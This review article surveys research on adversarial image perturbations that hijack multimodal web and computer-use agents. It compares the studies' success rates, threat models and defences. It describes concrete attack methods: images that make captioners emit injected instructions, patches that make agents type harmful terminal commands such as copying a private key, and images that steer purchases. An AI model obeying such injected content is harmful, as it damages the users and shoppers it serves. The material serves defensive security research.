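Since 2024, researchers have tested perturbations on agents that browse websites or operate a whole computer. Such an agent takes a screenshot, its model writes out the next step, and a program called a parser looks for a valid command in that text and runs it. The agent then takes a new screenshot and repeats the process.

### One seller's photograph

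Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested agents on VisualWebArena, a set of working test websites that includes a shop, a classified-ads site and a forum. They wrote 200 tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to add the attacker's product to the cart or report the wrong colour for it. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site and can alter only one of their own pictures. The picture covers less than 5% of the page, and each pixel value may change by up to 16 grey levels, a size at which some perturbations are much easier to see than others. A script checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. Every run starts on the page with the altered picture, so the results don't account for the chance that an agent never encounters it.

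The highest success rate was 67%, for an agent that used GPT-4V together with an open captioning model that described each picture in words. The attacker knew the captioning model's parameters and perturbed the image so that this model wrote the attacker's instruction as the caption. The caption then served as a prompt injection, and GPT-4V followed the instruction. When GPT-4o replaced GPT-4V, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text, but the agent achieved the attacker's goal in only 31% of tasks.

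Without an open captioner to attack, the attacker had to compute the perturbation on public CLIP encoders and hope it transferred. The success rate fell to 19% when GPT-4o wrote its own captions and to 10% when it worked from the screenshot alone. An attacker who could add text to the product listing succeeded 40% of the time. In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues found that the success of the CLIP attack depended heavily on what surrounded the picture. It worked 13% of the time for a small picture in a large screenshot with text that correctly described the original image, and 55% of the time for a larger picture in a small screenshot without such text.

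The experiments also covered two kinds of agent that check their own work. In one, an evaluator reviews the whole run and can send the agent back for a second try. In the other, a value function scores several possible actions and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. The attack success rate against the agent without either check was 31%.

| Added check | Attack reaches only the main model | Attack reaches both | Attack reaches only the check |
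|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

A check that sees only clean captions blocks some of the attacker's actions. But if it reads the same captions as the main model, it approves more of those actions and rejects some good ones, which makes the agent easier to hijack than it was without the check. The changes are 5 to 7 percentage points, or 10 to 14 tasks out of 200, so their exact size is uncertain. The result in the last column doesn't depend on such small differences, because the main model saw nothing altered there and the check alone misled the agent.

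### Wallpaper, social media posts and whole pages

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that use Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, to control a Windows computer. The attacker knows the model and controls a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either the middle of the desktop wallpaper or the picture in a social media post. An L-infinity limit keeps the change to each pixel small. The patch must make the model write a complete short program that either fills the computer's memory or opens a pornographic website. The published success rates count outputs that match the program exactly, whether or not the program then runs. It normally should, because the agent's software runs any Python code in the expected format.

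A patch computed for one request and one screenshot worked every time on that pair and often with other requests on the same screenshot, but never on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then computed each patch on 12 requests and 12 screenshots together. These patches worked on new requests and new screenshots every time if the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75–90% of the time if it picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do.

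Other changes to the agent reduced the attack's success more. When different software found and labelled the buttons on the screen, success fell to between 40% and 98%, even when the model always chose the most likely token. When the agent had to open a browser and find the social media page first, patches on new screenshots triggered the two programs 67% and 42% of the time. One patch computed on three versions of Llama 3.2 worked on all three at least 92% of the time but failed on a fourth. Bailey and colleagues' images also failed on models they had not been computed on.

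In Wang, Bloch and colleagues' *WebInject* (2025), the attacker owns or has hacked a website, controls an entire page, and again knows the model. The attacker perturbs the whole page by up to 16 grey levels to make the agent perform one exact action, usually a click at a randomly chosen point. This worked 96.3–97.5% of the time on each of the five open models, compared with 2.5–34.5% for pop-ups with written instructions.

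Computers adjust colours to suit each monitor, which changes the pixel values in a screenshot. Wang and colleagues found that perturbations that ignored this adjustment never worked, a problem the other teams don't mention. The attack's practical value is less clear, because someone who controls a page's code already decides what its buttons and links do. A seller who controls only one photograph on the page has much more to gain from steering a click. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) complain more broadly that research on web agents either assumes an attacker who knows the model or uses impractical settings.

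### Agents that shop

In *Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models*, Paredes La Torre (2026) built a small online shop and had two open models buy things in it in response to requests such as "buy a sweater". The attacker alters a product photograph by up to 16 grey levels. Two of the three attacks use the model's own parameters, and the third uses four CLIP encoders as surrogates. The table shows how often the agent bought the right product in 630 trials per condition.

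| Attack | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative method | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP surrogates | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The paper reports attack success rates of 52.6–66.9% on LLaVA and 6.5–15.5% on Qwen. It defines success as the agent buying the product the attacker chose, but each reported rate is exactly 100% minus the rate of correct purchases, so it includes mistakes the agents also make without an attack. Compared with the unattacked runs, correct purchases fell by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen.

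Paredes La Torre concludes that Qwen is much more robust. It was harder to fool with these three attacks, but there are good reasons to doubt that this would hold for better ones. The surrogate attack beat both attacks that used the model's own parameters, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of a faulty white-box attack. Wang and colleagues also succeeded 97.0% of the time against the same Qwen model with the same per-pixel limit, although they could alter the whole page and needed only the text of a click.

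In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) tested whether a perturbation could make a shopping agent disobey an instruction to choose the cheapest item. Anyone can check whether the agent obeyed. Their 200 scenarios imitated Amazon, eBay and Taobao, and each offered one cheap and one expensive product. The attacker sells the expensive product and alters only its photograph, by at most 8 grey levels. The attacker also knows the model and where the photograph will appear, which Qian and Kang admit is more than a merchant would normally know.

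Under attack, the phone agents Mobile-Agent-v2 and AppAgent chose the expensive product in 82% and 79% of scenarios, compared with 4% for both without an attack. On Mobile-Agent-v2, random noise of the same size raised the rate only to 7%, and a "Best Deal" banner raised it to 32%.

The price stayed legible on the screen. In successful attacks, 45% of the agents' written explanations acknowledged the high price but still presented the product as a basic or good-value option, 30% ignored the price, and 25% matched the product with its neighbour's price. Qian and Kang warn that these explanations may be after-the-fact rationalizations. They also found that the share of attention one model, Qwen-VL, gave to the price text fell from 28% to 11% under attack. This fits their idea that the altered picture draws attention away from the price, but it doesn't prove that the shift in attention caused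 the wrong choice.

### From text to command to damage

Two studies from autumn 2026 look much more closely at what happens after the model has written its answer. *AgentHijack*, by Liu and colleagues, follows 600 attempts to make an agent run a harmful command in the terminal, the window for typed commands. The 15 harmful goals include copying the user's private key to a folder the attacker chose, changing a settings file, deleting course notes and stopping a VPN service. The attacker controls a 700-by-500-pixel picture at a fixed place on a web page, knows the model, and may change each pixel value by about 32 grey levels.

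Liu and colleagues tested each goal on two web pages and with four harmless user requests, for a total of 120 attempts on each of five open models. They counted how often the model's text contained the full command, how often the parser recognized the intended action, and how often the computer changed as the attacker wanted.

| Model | Target text | Parsed action | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
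| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25.0% | 0% |
| All 600 attempts | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

More than three-quarters of the attacks that produced the intended text did no damage. UI-TARS would have ranked as the most vulnerable of the five models if only the text had been measured, yet it never caused the intended harm. The average also depends heavily on Qwen3.5-4B, which accounts for 67 of the 122 attempts with a real effect. The combined rate for the other four models is 11.5%.

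The models failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote malformed commands or explanations that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting, the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Some of these failures reflect limited ability and aren't evidence that the agent recognized an attack, so a more capable agent might cause harm in more cases when given the same text.

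The paper is unclear about where the first loss occurs. One part describes the text measure as an offline test on stored screenshots, and another as part of the live run. If the test was offline, the drop from 84.5% to 47.0% includes patches that stopped working once a browser displayed them, as well as text that the parser rejected.

The set-up also helped the attacker because all four of the user's harmless requests already required the agent to open a terminal. The patch mainly had to change what the agent typed there. In one successful run, the agent opened the terminal, ran the attacker's command and then continued with the software installation the user had requested. A user who looked only at the finished task might not have noticed the attack.

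Moving the patch defeated the attack. Liu and colleagues tested nine positions, with 12 attempts at each. The model wrote the target text in 11 of the 12 attempts at the original position and in none of the 96 at the other eight. This test counted only text, so the attack failed before the parsing step. An attacker would therefore need to know exactly where the picture will appear on the victim's screen, unless they computed the patch for many positions. Random patches didn't reliably produce the target text, and harmless pictures never triggered the attack.

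### Getting an agent to click on the attacker's product

The second autumn study, by Han and colleagues, does allow for changes in position. Its method, WebMirage, targets agents that label each item on a page and have the model answer with an action such as "click 3". The attacker supplies one image, such as a product photograph or a tutor's profile picture, and may change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. The attacker knows the model and the agent's code in advance but can't see or alter the running agent. The attack succeeds only if the browser clicks on the attacker's item.

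The tests covered 2,250 tasks, most of them on 13 public websites including Amazon, Airbnb and Care.com. Han and colleagues included only tasks that the agent had completed when not under attack and in which it had chosen an item other than the attacker's. Across four agent set-ups and six open models, the attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average. The best of three earlier methods, Chameleon, averaged 17.4%.

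Much of the difference comes from the labels. Chameleon trains its image to produce one fixed answer, such as "click 3". When the page reloads with its products reordered, number 3 may belong to a different seller. Han's team computed each perturbation over many arrangements of the page, with the correct label for each. They also targeted only the few words of the model's answer that the parser reads. That second choice alone raised the average from 70.4% to 91.9%, so an attacker who knows how the parser works can avoid part of the loss between text and action.

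The 91.9% comes from page arrangements the team used to compute the perturbations. On new arrangements, success fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points for shops, accommodation and tutoring. It fell by 5 to 8 points for home services such as babysitting, where the lowest rate for any model was 60.9%. A harder test used four suitable products, new neighbours and three new positions for the target. Success in that test averaged 80.0%.

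A single click might not lead to a purchase, so the team also let one of the agents, SeeAct, continue to the end of each task. SeeAct chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of these tasks and completed the purchase or booking in 86.9%. Most of the failures after the click came from login pages, pop-ups and loading errors, and the agent seldom abandoned the attacker's item.

However, the agents chose the attacker's item only 1.8–3.0% of the time when it was visible but irrelevant to the request. An attack that promotes a guitar is therefore likely to work on someone who asks for an inexpensive guitar, but probably not on someone who asks for a carpet.

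Success also depends on the size of the picture and the perturbation budget. In separate tests, the average success rate was 62.8% when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot and 97.4% when it filled 10%. On shopping tasks, it was 73.2% with a budget of 8 grey levels, 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32. Perturbations transferred to models closely related to the original 81.2–93.5% of the time, but to models from other families only 4.5–23.8%.

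### Why the success rates can't be ranked

WebMirage succeeded 91.9% of the time and AgentHijack 20.3%, but this doesn't make WebMirage four or five times as powerful, because AgentHijack attempts a harder task. Its patch has to make an agent type a complete command unrelated to the user's request. WebMirage only has to influence which of several suitable products the agent clicks on, when it was already going to click on one. Both attackers know the model, and AgentHijack's has a larger perturbation budget and usually a larger image to perturb. WebMirage also takes the parser into account from the start and prepares for pages that change, whereas AgentHijack computes its patch for a target text and a fixed position, then tests how much of the effect survives.

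The other studies differ in at least as many ways.

| Study | What the attacker alters | What the attacker knows | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One picture, 16 levels | The captioner | Attacker's goal achieved | 31–67% |
| Wu and colleagues | One picture, 16 levels | Only public surrogates | Attacker's goal achieved | 10–19% |
| Aichberger and colleagues | A seventh of the screen | The model | Exact text of a program | 75–100% |
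| Wang and colleagues | The whole page, 16 levels | The model | Exact text of an action | 96–98% |
| Paredes La Torre, LLaVA | A product photograph, 16 levels | The model, or surrogates | Any failure to buy the right product | 53–67% |
| Qian and Kang | A product photograph, 8 levels | The model and the layout | Expensive product chosen | 79–82% |
| Liu and colleagues | A fixed region, 32 levels | The model | Real change to the computer | 20% |
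| Han and colleagues | One image, 16 levels | The model and the agent's code | Click carried out | 92% |

Among attacks that altered anything larger than a single photograph, the two highest success rates come from studies that measured success by the model's text output. AgentHijack's rate for text, 84.5%, is similar. *TRAP* (2025) reports that altered images redirected the choices of several open models 100% of the time, but that doesn't make it more dangerous than an attack that copies a private key one time in five.

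The same method can have very different success rates in different tests. Qian and Kang cite a rate of up to 84.5% for Chameleon, reported by its creators, but it averaged 17.4% in the WebMirage tests. The method of Wu and colleagues scored 9–16% in the same tests. Han and colleagues had to adapt both methods to a task they weren't designed for, so their comparison shows that the older attacks work poorly when labels change, but it is weak evidence of how well they work on their original tasks.

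### Defences and what they cost

A defence has to stop attacks without making the agent useless. The table gives figures for both protection and usefulness from the two studies that tested the most defences. Han and colleagues start from 100% accuracy because they kept only tasks the agents could already do.

| Defence | Tested by | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qian and Kang | 82% | 96% |
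| JPEG compression | Qian and Kang | 72% | 94% |
| Blurring | Qian and Kang | 68% | 92% |
| Robust image encoder | Qian and Kang | 58% | 93% |
| Training on preferences (AdPO) | Qian and Kang | 53% | 95% |
| Check before acting | Qian and Kang | 12% | 88% |
| Check and robust encoder | Qian and Kang | 9% | 87% |
| None | Han and colleagues | 91.9% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | Han and colleagues | 75.2% | 89.3% |
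| Blurring | Han and colleagues | 82.5% | 100% |
| Random noise, 8 levels | Han and colleagues | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Random noise, 16 levels | Han and colleagues | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| Detector of injected text | Han and colleagues | 86.5% | 98.6% |
| Comparison with separate captions | Han and colleagues | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Risk rating of each action | Han and colleagues | 91.9% | 100% |

Degrading the images is a poor defense because noise strong enough to halve the attack's success rate also makes the agent fail four tasks in ten. A robust encoder reduces accuracy much less but still fails to stop more than half of the attacks.

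The best result came from checking the constraint before the agent acts. Qian and Kang recommend that a separate component, such as a program that reads and compares the prices, confirm the choice before the agent may click. Combining this check with a robust encoder reduced attack success from 82% to 9%, but it also reduced accuracy without an attack from 96% to 87%. Nearly all of the gain came from the check, as adding the encoder prevented about six more wrong choices in 200 scenarios.

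This works because a simple program can verify which item is cheapest, but it couldn't check a request for a pleasant-looking guitar. The reported tests also used the original attack, not one adapted to the check, and Qian and Kang point out that an attacker could target the text reader instead. The check may then fail in the same way as the evaluators of 2024, which helped only while the attack didn't reach them.

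Some defences work against only one kind of attack. Wu and colleagues had the main model describe each picture separately and overrule captions that disagreed with its description. This reduced the success of their captioner attack to almost nothing, but it required many more calls to the model because most of their pages had over ten pictures. The same defence barely affected WebMirage, which doesn't use a captioner. Telling the model to distrust odd instructions didn't help in the 2024 study, and rewording the untrusted text lowered the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%.

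Han and colleagues also designed a defence against their own attack, giving every item a new random label at each step so that an attacker could not design an image to target a known label. On shopping tasks, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 11.7%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 100% to 15.9%, so the agents could no longer do most of the tasks. Training models to use random labels might help, but nobody has shown that the defence would still work after such training.

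Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a check that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, so altered pixels cannot reach it. It seems well suited to catching AgentHijack's commands, because copying a private key is unrelated to a request to note down the Python version. It would probably miss WebMirage's attacks, because clicking on one guitar looks as reasonable as clicking on another. The tool that rated the risk of each action stopped none of those attacks. Liu and colleagues propose extra confirmation for terminal commands, but they did not test it either.

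### Commercial agents and real attacks

None of these studies tests a commercial agent that was current in late 2026, and the nearest evidence comes from older models. When Qian and Kang used two open models as surrogates for their perturbations, GPT-4o picked the expensive product 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 39% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35%. With one surrogate, the rates were 9–13%. Each model only had to choose a point on a single screenshot, not complete a purchase or any other task. In complete runs on test websites, Wu and colleagues' attack, computed on CLIP, succeeded against GPT-4o 10–19% of the time.

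The 2026 transfer experiments included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but tested only the models' descriptions, not their actions. Wang and colleagues lacked the computing power to use several surrogate models, so they left out closed models.

The studies also document no perturbation attack on an agent outside research. The experiments used test sites, isolated computers or the researchers' own pages. When Han and colleagues worked with public websites, they swapped the picture inside their own browser, so the sites never received the altered version. This protected real shoppers but left uploading untested. A dishonest seller would have to upload the picture, and the site might compress or resize it before any agent saw it. JPEG compression alone lowered WebMirage's success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%.
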